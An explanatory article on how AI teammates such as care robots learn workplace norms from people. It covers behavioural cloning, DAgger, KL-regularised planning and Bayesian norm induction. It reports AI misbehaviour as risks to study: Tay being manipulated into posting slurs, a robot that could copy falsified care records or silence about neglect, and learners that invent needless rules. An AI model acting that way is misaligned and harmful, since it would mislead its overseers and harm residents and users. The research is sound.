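# How AI Teammates Learn Social Norms from People Without Copying Their Bad Behaviour

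## What an AI teammate learns from people, and why some of it is unwanted

An AI teammate is an AI system that works alongside people, such as a robot in a care home or a software agent that shares a task list with an office team. Its developers can give it instructions, but workplaces run largely on unwritten rules, which newcomers learn from the people who already follow them. Researchers have built several methods for machines to learn these rules the same way. But a care worker who shows a robot how to hand over a shift may also expose it to unwanted behaviour, such as speaking impatiently to residents when he is tired.

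*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can pick up unfamiliar rules, starts with the example of a new employee's first day at a care home. She has to find out where she can walk in the common room without disturbing anyone, when she may change the television channel, and how the residents queue for snacks. No handbook covers this, so she learns by watching, making mistakes and adjusting when a colleague gives her a look. A care robot starting work there has to learn the same things.

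### The basic terms

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about which behaviour is acceptable, such as the snack queue. Taking milk in coffee is not a norm, even if many of the staff do it, because nobody demands it of anyone else. This contrast comes from *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper on what a machine would need to represent and learn human norms.

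A sanction is a response that penalises a violation. If the robot rolls to the front of the queue, a nurse can sanction it by snapping at it or by quietly no longer giving it jobs. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) stresses quiet sanctions such as silence, avoidance and exclusion, which show the offender that something was wrong but not what. It also notes that groups enforce "silly rules", which have no bearing on anyone's welfare, as vigorously as useful ones. A likely example in a common room is a rule about who sits in which armchair.

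Researchers disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. Li and colleagues include them, defining a norm in their test as a public sorting of behaviour into permitted and forbidden, backed by sanctions that everyone can see. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* leaves them out, defining a norm as a rule that enough people follow and demand of each other, since a community may have norms that nobody has ever needed to enforce. A machine that recognises norms only by their sanctions will miss these unenforced norms.

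In training, a demonstration is a record of the situations someone faced and the actions they took in them. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to collect demonstrations from nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours who look after older people. They will teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms by moving the arms through the motions, over up to three visits.

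A developer can use demonstrations to train a policy, which is the rule or model that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When the care robot reaches a closed bedroom door at seven in the morning, for example, its policy might be to knock with probability 0.9 and go straight in with probability 0.1. Imitation learning means training the policy to act as the demonstrators did. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict what the demonstrator did in a given situation, such as what the nurse did at that door at that hour.

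Preference learning uses people's judgements instead of their actions. The head nurse picks the better of two recordings of the robot waking a resident, or she rates each one, or the system logs her reaction on the spot. Developers often use such judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores behaviour, so that the robot can practise using those scores without a nurse watching. Ideally, the reward model would give a high score to drawing the curtains gently and a low one to switching on the ceiling light.

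### Common is not the same as approved

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people approve or disapprove of. People easily confuse the two because they usually coincide. Copying the majority is a good shortcut most of the time.

Cialdini and his co-authors tested the distinction with litter. They put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage, which they had either cleaned or covered in rubbish, and watched what 139 returning drivers did with them. In the clean garage 11% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 41% in the littered one, although people presumably disapproved of littering equally in both. When an accomplice first dropped a handbill in plain view, the gap widened to 6% against 54%. If drivers had simply copied the accomplice,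 more of them should have littered in the clean garage than the 14% who did when the accomplice walked past without dropping anything. Seeing one person litter there seems, if anything, to have reminded drivers that nobody else had, although the drop from 14% to 6% was not statistically significant on its own.

In a later field experiment, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) compared the two kinds of norm. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* describes how they put signs along paths in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors kept taking fossil wood. Under a sign saying that many past visitors had taken wood, 7.92% of the marked pieces disappeared, compared with 1.67% under a sign asking people not to take any. Both signs were meant to discourage theft, but the first also presented it as normal.

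An imitation learner is in a worse position than those visitors, since demonstrations show it only what people do, not what they should do. Hand washing in care homes shows how much the two can differ. For *Hand hygiene compliance and its drivers in long-term care facilities*, Haenen, de Greeff and colleagues (2022) sent observers to 23 wards in 14 Dutch facilities. The observers told staff that they were looking at patient safety in general, and recorded 1,691 moments at which World Health Organization guidance calls for clean hands. Staff cleaned their hands at 17% of those moments, and at 9% of the moments before clean or aseptic procedures, where it matters a good deal.

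A policy cloned perfectly from that average would clean its grippers 17% of the time, but one that always took the most likely action would never clean them. A system can therefore behave worse than the people it copied.

Yet in a questionnaire on the same wards, 75% of nurses and nurse assistants said they would speak to a colleague who skipped hand hygiene. 79% said their colleagues strictly followed the guidelines, which is very hard to reconcile with what the observers saw. Only 36% of staff returned a usable questionnaire, and people overrate themselves and their teams in surveys. Even allowing generously for both problems, most staff endorse the hand hygiene norm although few follow it.

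One remedy is to ask separately what is right and what people do. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers ask a language model both "Is it right to report?" and "Do people report?" about the same dilemma. A care robot also needs to keep the two answers separate, and data on how often people report can only answer the second question.

### Three kinds of evidence

Partners are the people who work or interact with the system and whose behaviour it can learn from. They give it evidence about social norms through what they do, what they penalise and what they approve of, but each kind of evidence has gaps.

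People's behaviour is the most plentiful evidence about norms, but it reveals little about prohibitions. As *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* explains, someone who obeys a prohibition typically does nothing that an observer could see. The robot can watch a hundred nurses not read a resident's letters without gaining a data point about the rule. Behaviour also mixes norms with wants. At a beach kiosk everybody queues and everybody eats ice cream, but only the queueing is a norm. A learner can get some help from noticing that people would rather not wait, so something must be making them queue, and that they queue in much the same way but eat in all sorts of ways.

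Sanctions are direct evidence of what a group forbids, but they occur only when someone commits a violation and a witness is willing to object. In care homes, witnesses are often unwilling. In *Making Neglect Invisible*, nursing home staff in Norway described a culture in which they left neglect unreported and protected one another. A robot that treated silence as approval would conclude that its colleagues accepted all of this. The Dutch figures suggest the same problem. If three-quarters of staff really objected whenever a colleague skipped hand washing, they would be objecting all day. They probably don't notice, or don't say anything.

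Approval is the scarcest of the three in ordinary life. People rarely praise someone for standing in line. They mostly praise behaviour that exceeds a norm, so spontaneous approval reveals little about the norm itself. This is one reason developers deliberately collect comparisons and ratings.

### What a faithful copy would contain

People in a care home can show prejudice without seeming hostile. A familiar example is elderspeak, a way of talking to old people with a high pitch, exaggerated intonation, pet names, and "we" for "you", as in "we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" Research reviewed in *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) found it in two out of three nursing home conversations. Many older people find it patronising, and it doubles the likelihood that people with dementia resist care. García wants staff to keep some of it, because shorter sentences and repetition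 help some listeners. A filter that removed all elderspeak from the robot's training data would therefore remove these useful habits too.

*Elder abuse in Norwegian nursing homes* (Botngård, Eide and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for aggression from a survey of 3,693 nursing staff in 100 homes. Over the past year, 76% had seen a colleague commit at least one act of abuse or neglect, and 60.3% admitted to committing one themselves. Nearly half (48.7%) had seen a colleague yell at a resident, and 27.1% said they had done so. The figures are self-reported and count anyone with a single incident in twelve months, so they don't show that most care is abusive. Still, a year of recordings from an ordinary home would very likely contain some yelling.

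Deception is harder to spot. For *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses at one Chinese hospital. One described recording every patient in rooms 9 to 16 as lying on the left side at ten o'clock and on the right at twelve. Others said that when they were busy, they filled in hourly readings from the neighbouring hours. A robot that learned record-keeping from such files would learn to record checks that nobody had made. It could not tell the false entries from the true ones because they look the same on the page.

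Some deception is meant kindly. In *Care That Matters*, researchers observed care staff mixing medicine into yogurt without telling the resident, and assuring a woman whose husband had died years earlier that he was at the cottage with their son. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* records that many professional carers admit to telling such lies because the truth can cause real distress, even where their codes of practice forbid it. Whether a robot should learn this from them depends on how one defines and tests "undesirable", which the section on standards discusses.

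Faithful copying reproduces all of this because behavioural cloning trains a policy only to predict the demonstrator's next action. A kind word and a false entry count equally if they are equally predictable. Rarity offers limited protection because the policy's predictions depend on the situation. Yelling may occur for only a minute or two a year in a home, but it presumably clusters in certain moments, such as the third attempt to dress a resident who keeps pulling away, and its learned probability could be quite high in those moments. The habits may also reinforce each other. A robot that copied the elderspeak would meet more resistance, so it would more often be in the situations where its demonstrators yelled.

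### Tay

The best-known case of a machine learning the wrong things from its partners is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within 24 hours users had it posting racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs, and Microsoft took it offline. On 25 March Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published an apology (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). He wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, that they did not reflect how it had designed Tay, and that Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

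Lee attributed the trouble to malice that Microsoft had failed to foresee. (The July 2025 case of xAI's chatbot Grok was an example of copying within a conversation.) The care home is harder in one way, because nobody there is trying to corrupt the robot. It learns its worst behaviour from decent people on a bad shift, and a developer who screens only for trolls will miss this.

### Where a filter can act

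A developer who wants the snack queue without the yelling can intervene at three points.

One way to keep an AI teammate from learning unwanted behaviour is to delete bad recordings, or everything from an unreliable source, before training begins. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tried versions of this on chatbot feedback, including one that discards everything a user contributed when too many of that user's labels look wrong. In a care home, discarding everything from one nurse could also remove good examples, because the nurse who yells may be the one who lifts residents most safely.

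Another is the training objective, the quantity that training tries to maximise. The reward that Li and colleagues define for the newcomer in their test has this form:

reward = task reward − λω

Here ω is 1 if the newcomer's move draws a sanction and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. In the simulated communities, every violation draws a sanction at once, but real colleagues are less reliable. Suppose skipping a hygiene step saves the robot time worth g in task reward, and someone objects with probability p. The expected penalty outweighs the gain only if pλ is greater than g. If staff object one time in ten, λ has to be more than ten times the gain, and if they never object, no value of λ is large enough.

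The last point is the chosen action, which the policy proposes and a separate component checks before the robot acts. Wynn and colleagues built such a component for language models, called a normative module, which edits the newcomer's draft message to fit the norm it has inferred from the group. In the care home it might change "let's take our pill, sweetie" to "here is your pill, Mrs Berg". But on a ward where everybody says "sweetie", a module that infers its norm from the staff might add the word.

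## Imitating how partners act

Behavioural cloning trains a policy, usually a neural network, to predict what a person did in each situation during a recorded shift. Developers first split the recording into steps and note the situation and the person's action at each one. A loss function then measures how badly the policy predicts those actions, and training adjusts the policy to lower that loss over many passes through the steps.

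The usual choice is the logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/M) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

M is the number of recorded steps, sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is what the person did, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy assigned to that action. Suppose the care robot's policy assigns 0.9 to knocking on a bedroom door and 0.1 to walking straight in. A step where the nurse knocked adds −log 0.9, about 0.11, to the sum, and a step where she walked in adds −log 0.1, about 2.30, regardless of whether she should have knocked.

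Among situations that look the same to the policy, this loss is lowest when the policy gives each action a probability equal to its frequency in the recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also describes the most basic version of cloning, which counts the steps where the policy and the person chose differently. That count is lowest when the policy always takes the most common action, so a clone of the Dutch care staff trained this way would never clean its grippers.

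### Why small errors grow

When a policy makes a mistake, it changes the situation it faces next, whereas a mistake by a program that labels photographs doesn't affect the next photograph. A robot that reaches for a resident's sleeve a second too early may startle her. If no nurse in the recordings ever startled anyone that way, the policy has no example of how to respond, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

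Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over a task of T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. π* is the demonstrator's policy, and ε is how often the clone errs in situations that the demonstrator meets. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the clone can err, and the other from the number of later steps that an error can spoil. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, errors that each affected only one step would add 0.1 to the cost on average, but the bound allows an increase of 10. This is the worst case, although the added cost does grow quadratically with T in some problems.

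In their remedy, DAgger, developers let the clone act, ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation it got into, add her answers to the data and train again on everything. After enough rounds, the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the demonstrator could recover from a wrong action within a few steps. DAgger may also help with learning norms, because a nurse asked what to do will perhaps describe the approved behaviour instead of the usual one, and the two differed widely on the Dutch wards.

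Foster and colleagues showed that the gap need not grow quadratically, even without such questions. It grows only in proportion to T when training uses the logarithmic loss, a single policy covers all steps, and the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Their main results assume that the policy can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. If the demonstrator's behaviour varies, the gap can grow quadratically again unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Care staff who knock one morning and not the next are demonstrators of this kind.

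All of these results measure only how close the clone comes to the demonstrator, yelling included.

### A clone as a practice partner

Developers can also use a clone to predict the partner and choose the AI's own actions some other way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a kitchen game modelled on the video game Overcooked. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points. Most of the five kitchens were designed to be awkward. In one, the chefs have to get around a ring-shaped corridor without blocking each other.

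At the time, the best-known game-playing agents trained against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues compared an agent that trained alongside a behavioural clone of human players with self-play agents and with agents trained in a population of other agents. They trained the clone on half of the roughly 16 games recorded in each kitchen, and trained a second clone on the other half to stand in for people during testing.

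The self-play agents did very well with each other but badly with the human stand-in. The agent that had practised with a clone did much better with the stand-in, and a plain clone in the agent's role tended to score between the two. Sixty people then played with the agents. The clone-trained agent beat both the self-play agent and the plain clone in three kitchens, and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to adapt to an agent that didn't adapt to them. In some kitchens, a person playing with the clone-trained agent outscored two people playing together.

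The researchers also saw that, in the ring kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent could lead or follow. It had learned something close to an unwritten norm about who steps aside.

A care robot built this way could predict that a tired nurse would snap at a resident and plan around it, without any tendency to snap itself. Its own behaviour would depend on its reward. The kitchen agent was rewarded for soup, and it carried plates to the pot by the shortest route even when a person was in the way.

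The clones had trouble with unfamiliar situations. They sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. The researchers had also filtered the data, removing games that scored below roughly what one person could earn alone.

Filtering by score can treat a partner's preferences as mistakes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes a player who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with partners who all played for the score ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless. A good teammate would have gone along with the player's preference, even though it looked like an error by the game's points.

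Researchers still use these kitchens. *BCR-DRL* (2024) used the human clones from 2019 as partners, and *CooT* (2025) had people play with seven agents in each of three kitchens. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people tried four agents in the ring kitchen. Only the agent trained on a varied set of conventions scored above the average for playing with an expert human.

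### Planning that stays close to people

Carroll's agent used the clone only to predict its partner. Another approach lets the clone influence the agent's own choices too, but allows the agent to depart from it for a good enough reason. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, call their version piKL. Each player i maximises

U(πᵢ) = u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

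Here u is the expected payoff given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ, and τᵢ is the anchor, a policy trained to imitate people. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's policy πᵢ departs from the anchor, as the average of log(πᵢ/τᵢ) over the actions the agent takes. The weight λ sets how heavily that departure is penalised.

When payoffs are fixed, the probability of an action a under the best policy is proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ). The agent starts from how often people take the action, τ(a), and scales that up or down according to its payoff, u(a).

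Suppose a resident pulls away for the third time while someone is dressing her, and staff snap at her 30% of the time when this happens. The table shows how often the robot would snap in two cases. In the first, staying calm earns one more point of reward than snapping. In the second, snapping earns one more point than staying calm, for example because the reward depends only on how fast she gets dressed.

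| λ | Staying calm pays more | Snapping pays more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 32% |
| 1 | 14% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 99.99% |

A large penalty λ leaves the human habit of snapping almost unchanged. When the penalty is small, the habit disappears if snapping lowers the payoff and becomes nearly universal if snapping raises it. A developer who doesn't trust the reward should therefore keep λ large and accept some snapping.

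The anchor also limits what the robot can improve. If τ(a) is close to zero, even a good payoff may not raise the action's probability much. The Diplomacy version of the planner considers at most 30 actions per player, drawn from the clone's most likely actions. On a ward where nobody knocks, a robot with such a shortlist might never consider knocking.

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, in the variant without talking. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat planners that had no anchor by about 5% in score, and by about 6% in predicting people. Staying a little closer to human play made it stronger, which makes sense in a game where success depends on the other players. (Cicero, Meta's later Diplomacy agent, which also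 negotiates in words, uses a descendant of this planner.)

The chess experiments started from Maia, a family of programs trained to imitate players of a given rating. The version trained on players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of those players' moves. Adding a search that stayed close to Maia's choices raised this to 54.3%, and with the best settings the combined program also won most of its games against Maia alone. People plan ahead, so a program that plans a little resembles them more than one that only copies their moves.

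Copying can by itself remove mistakes particular to one person, but not mistakes that most people share. The weakest versions of Maia seem to play better than the people they imitate if they stick to their most likely moves, because everyone else's good moves outweigh one player's blunders. In a care home, the same method could remove one nurse's odd pet name for a resident, but it would make hand hygiene worse because lapses are common.

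### When the partner adapts

Real partners change their behaviour in response to the AI. In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) imagine a team lead who brings an AI assistant into her software firm. The assistant assigns work unfairly to colleagues who have mentioned personal constraints, so they stop mentioning them. It doesn't ask about these constraints, perhaps because it learned from conversations between human colleagues, who had less reason to hide them.

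The same three researchers analyse the problem mathematically in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2025). Two players with private preferences play the same game for T rounds, and each can base the next action on everything that has happened. If each player has N actions, a round has N² possible outcomes, so t rounds have N²ᵗ possible histories. Even with two actions, there are about a million possible histories after ten rounds and about a trillion after twenty. A pure imitator can only guess what to do after a history it has never seen, so the number of recorded games it needs grows exponentially with T.

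To do better, the researchers assume that the people in question are "socially intelligent", which combines two properties:

- **Consistency.** Whoever the partner is, each person earns on average nearly as much as the best single action would have earned in hindsight.
- **Compatibility.** Any two people from the group very probably do about as well as in some efficient equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by leaving alone, and that no other such pair improves on for both.

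Neither property is enough on its own. Consistent people may have settled into a poor routine, and even unlimited recordings of it might not show a newcomer how to do better. People who are compatible but not consistent may punish one wrong move for the rest of the game, so the newcomer has to imitate them perfectly.

When both hold, the newcomer can imitate and then commit. It copies the group for the first T̃ rounds, long enough for play to settle into a pattern that is good for both. It then draws a fixed strategy, chosen so that the partner's best reply should on average earn the partner at least as much as before. A consistent partner will find a reply about that good, so the newcomer no longer needs to know what a human would do next. Çelikok and colleagues bound the part of the partner's loss that comes from having too little data by

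N^(2(T̃+1)) · |Θ| · T̃² · log K / K

where K is the number of recorded games and |Θ| the number of possible preference types. The exponent contains the length of the imitation phase and not the length of the game. With two actions and three imitated rounds, the first factor is 256. For imitation through all twenty rounds, it would be about 4.4 trillion.

A short imitation phase presumably also copies fewer bad habits. But the theorem measures success by the partner's payoff, so a robot could succeed by that measure while people outside the game, such as nursing home residents, are harmed. The Norwegian nursing home staff who didn't report each other's neglect could well satisfy both assumptions, and a robot that learned to cooperate with them would keep quiet too. The recordings must also include each person's preferences, which few workplaces write down.

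### Pedestrians and vehicles

In July 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Beijing Normal University published *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, which reports an experiment comparing imitation with explicit principles. They had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Players could only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. They played in groups of three, with a simple program as the fourth player, and never knew whom they were facing. This produced 3,456 games between two people, each lasting about six seconds.

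Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 points were gone. Whoever crossed first got another 50. If they collided, the vehicle's score became −100 and the pedestrian's −150. In the balanced starting position, both would reach the crossing after ten seconds at their initial speeds, so at least one had to change speed to avoid a collision.

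The researchers sorted the games by the two players' combined score. In the best games, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In middling games, both sped up before one gave way, and in the worst, they crashed. The researchers drew three principles from comparing these groups.

**Outcome predictability** means that both players can tell early how the encounter will end. The researchers trained a network to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first, collision) at each moment. They computed the entropy of these estimates, −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. They summed the entropy over each game, and a total of 5.27 separated the best games from the rest.

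**Value alignment** means one player presses ahead while the other gives way. Yang and colleagues measure it using social value orientation, a psychological concept for how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff relative to their own. They express this as an angle, arctan(reward to the other / reward to self), from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In good games, the two players' angles soon add up to about 90°. A lower sum means both are pressing ahead, and a higher sum means both are giving way. The researchers compute the rewards from the players' speeds, so someone who slows down out of confusion counts as altruistic.

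**Advantage awareness** means that the player in the better position goes first. The researchers measured how often the vehicle crossed first with different combinations of starting positions and speeds. The player with a head start usually went first. When the starts were equal, the vehicle went first more often, which the researchers attribute to its smaller collision penalty.

They then wrote the three principles into the prompts of five language models. Without the principles, three of the models raised the estimated risk of collision above the human level but did not get across first any more often. The language models were too slow to play live, so the team trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under different prompts. Another 24 people played against these networks.

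Pairs made up of a person and the norm-informed agent scored 43% more than pairs of people, and nearly four times as much as pairs made up of a person and the unprompted agent. The people paired with the norm-informed agent averaged 68 points themselves, more than people did with any other agent.

Some of this gain did not depend on a theory of norms. A model that gave avoiding collisions more weight than crossing first came within 12% of the norm-informed agent, roughly 28% above the human pairs. The 43% gain is in joint scores, but the researchers paid the people in those pairs by the rank of their individual scores, which gave them a reason to compete.

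### Training only on the best games

Yang and colleagues also tested imitating only good behaviour. They cloned four agents from the human games, using the same kind of network and training as for the norm-informed agent. One learned only from the best-scoring games, two from progressively broader selections, and one from all the games, including those with collisions. Each agent played 1,000 games in each role with every other agent, including the ones copied from language models.

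The agent trained only on the best games did worse than the other three clones. The researchers suggest this was because its training data had no examples of people recovering from failed coordination. Ross and colleagues analysed the same weakness, but here it came from filtering out the other games. In the best games, one player gives way early, so the agent has little data on what to do when both players accelerate. An agent trained on all the games has examples of people braking at that point.

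The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The best-only agent presumably had fewer examples to learn from, and the study reports no comparison with an equally small random sample. A joint score is also a poor guide to who behaved well. A player who charges at the crossing ends up in the best group if the other player is patient, but collides if the other player is stubborn. Selecting by outcome may therefore have kept some reckless driving that was harmless only because the other person was cautious. These clones also played only against other programs, so nobody knows how they would have done with people.

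Even so, the result suggests a risk in cleaning up a care robot's data by deleting every shift that went badly. This would remove the yelling, but also the example of a nurse who steps back, waits a minute and tries again with a different jumper. A developer could instead keep the bad shifts and label what was wrong in them, a method covered in the section on good and bad demonstrations.

None of the four clones matched the norm-informed agent, which was itself a clone of a language model following written principles. The experiment therefore supports the claim that, with the same training method, copying a demonstrator who followed the principles worked better than copying people, even people at their best. This is narrower than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination.

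They also trained two agents by trial and error, one on its own score and one with extra rewards for following the principles. The first agent scored well at its partners' expense. The second scored higher and was better for its partners. However, its reward also included the two players' combined expected score and a heavier penalty for collision risk, so the principles may not account for all of the improvement.

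All of these comparisons measured success by the experimenters' point system. Nobody asked the players which behaviour they found considerate, and the game included no signs of disapproval or thanks. Braking to let someone pass reduced the score, so polite driving counted as worse performance. The instructions for the norm-informed agent even allowed the vehicle to be more assertive because it would lose fewer points in a collision, although in many countries drivers have to give way at a marked crossing. If the vehicle had lost 300 points for a collision, the same method would probably have taught it to wait.

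## Inferring the rule from compliance and sanctions

A robot can also learn from people's behaviour by inferring the rule behind it and then planning within that rule. The difference from cloning matters most when somebody breaks the rule. If a nurse yells at a resident who has pulled away for the third time, a robot trained by cloning takes the yelling as an example to copy, while one that has inferred "don't yell at residents" classifies it as a violation.

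The system here has to infer the rule from who complies, who doesn't and how others react, whereas the norm-informed agent in the pedestrian and vehicle study had written principles.

### Evidence from a detour

Suppose that people in the common room seem to walk around a certain patch of floor. There may be a norm against entering it, or the patch may simply not be on their way. Before seeing anyone, the robot gives the norm a probability of 0.05. It assumes that a person takes a detour with probability 0.9 if the norm exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. After one detour, Bayes' rule gives

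P(norm | detour) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

The later steps are easier to follow using odds, the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds start at 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Each detour triples them, because a detour is three times as likely if the norm exists (0.9) as if it doesn't (0.3). A second detour raises the robot's belief to 0.32 and a third to about 0.59.

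Then someone walks straight across. This has probability 0.1 if the norm exists and 0.7 if it doesn't, so the odds fall to a seventh of their previous value and the robot's belief drops to about 0.17. It takes two more detours to get back above 0.59. To reach 0.95, the robot needs six detours in a row, or eight if one person walks across.

This inference depends on the two assumed probabilities. If a parked wheelchair blocks the patch, people walk around it whether or not there is a norm. Both probabilities are then equally high, so the detours aren't evidence for or against a norm, however many there are.

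### Norms in a simulated orchard

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built agents that reason this way. They used Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of games for groups of agents, to make a world with apple trees and a river. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty. Some agents are cleaners, some are farmers, and the rest have no special job.

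A norm in this world is a yes-or-no test of an agent's behaviour, and it comes in two forms. A prohibition forbids an action that would have a certain result, such as moving onto a square that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds more than 30% of the river dirty has to clean it within 20 steps.

The floor example assumed the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, but Oldenburg and Tan's learner calculates its own by planning. For each candidate norm, it works out how valuable every action would be to another agent that wanted apples and obeyed the norm. It takes the probability of an action to be proportional to exp(Q), where Q is that value. An agent that walks around ripe apples is strong evidence of a prohibition, because an agent that wanted apples would otherwise have gone straight to them. People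 obeying a prohibition usually do nothing visible, and the learner partly solves this problem by looking for cases where they give up something they want.

Two assumptions keep the calculation manageable. The learner assumes that all other agents know and follow the norms, so it doesn't have to guess what each one believes. It also updates its belief in each norm as if no other norm existed. Otherwise it would have to consider about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations of the 68 candidate norms in the experiment.

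The learner then subtracts the expected cost of violations from its ordinary reward R:

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h)

The sum runs over the candidate norms. P(ν) is the learner's belief in norm ν, C(ν) is the penalty the designer assigns to breaking it, and ν(h) is 1 if the learner's behaviour h breaks the norm and 0 if not. Suppose crossing the patch of floor saves the robot time worth 2 points, and C is 5. The robot goes around if its belief is 0.59, because the expected penalty is about 2.9, but walks across if its belief is 0.17, because the expected penalty is then only about 0.8.

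This penalty applies even if nobody would object, unlike the sanction penalty in Li and colleagues' test. A robot with such a reward would follow the hygiene rules when working alone on a night shift, provided it believed the rules existed. In the experiments, the agents used simpler versions of the calculation. They either obeyed every norm whose probability passed a threshold, or drew a set of norms at random according to their beliefs and obeyed that set for ten steps.

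In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five of the 68 norms. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn norms by trial and error need millions. The group also collected more apples, and far fewer fields dried up, when the experienced agents followed these norms than when they followed none.

The newcomer did poorly at inferring a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, reaching an average belief of only 0.4 that the duty existed. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed. The newcomer took the missed payments as a sign that there was no such duty.

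Hand hygiene on the Dutch wards would lead to the same mistake. The method counts a rule as a norm if agents obey it at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the allowed violation rate. With 17% compliance, ε would have to be at least 0.83 for hand hygiene to count, and at that level almost anything would count as a norm. The method suits the rule against yelling much better, because even people who sometimes yell obey it nearly all the time.

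### Learning too many rules

The newcomer in the orchard also came to believe in many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found, on average, 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the norms it believed in were real.

More observation made this worse. A quarter of the way through, 47% of the norms the newcomer had inferred were real. Some of the false ones prohibited things that had never happened for other reasons. For example, it inferred that it must not move when more than 55% of the river was dirty, but nobody had ever done so because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. It also accepted several overlapping versions of the same rule because it evaluated each one separately.

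Norms can also arise without experienced agents to learn from. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together, they converged on a shared set of norms, many of them useless. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the built-in penalty for violations. An agent that suspects a norm exists may obey it to be safe, and the others may then take its compliance as evidence of the norm. Several robots on one ward might end up avoiding the same armchair this way, even if no person had ever cared about it.

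Obligations were harder to pass on than prohibitions. When the researchers replaced old agents with new ones, a limit on eating apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Only agents with the same job could demonstrate them, and an agent that resampled its norms every ten steps often gave up on an obligation halfway through.

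The list of candidate rules can keep a robot from learning bad ones, although Oldenburg and Tan don't present it that way. A robot can't infer "ignore residents who ring twice" if that rule isn't on the list, but it also can't learn a local rule that its developers never thought of.

### What a reprimand adds

Oldenburg and Tan left sanctions out of their experiments, although they note that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to comply. In the floor example, an objection can turn a violation from evidence against the norm into evidence for it. Suppose people object to half of all crossings if the norm exists, and to one in a hundred if it doesn't, perhaps because they are in a bad mood. After three detours, the robot's belief that the norm exists is 0.59. A crossing that draws an objection raises it to 0.91, while one that draws no objection lowers it to 0.09.

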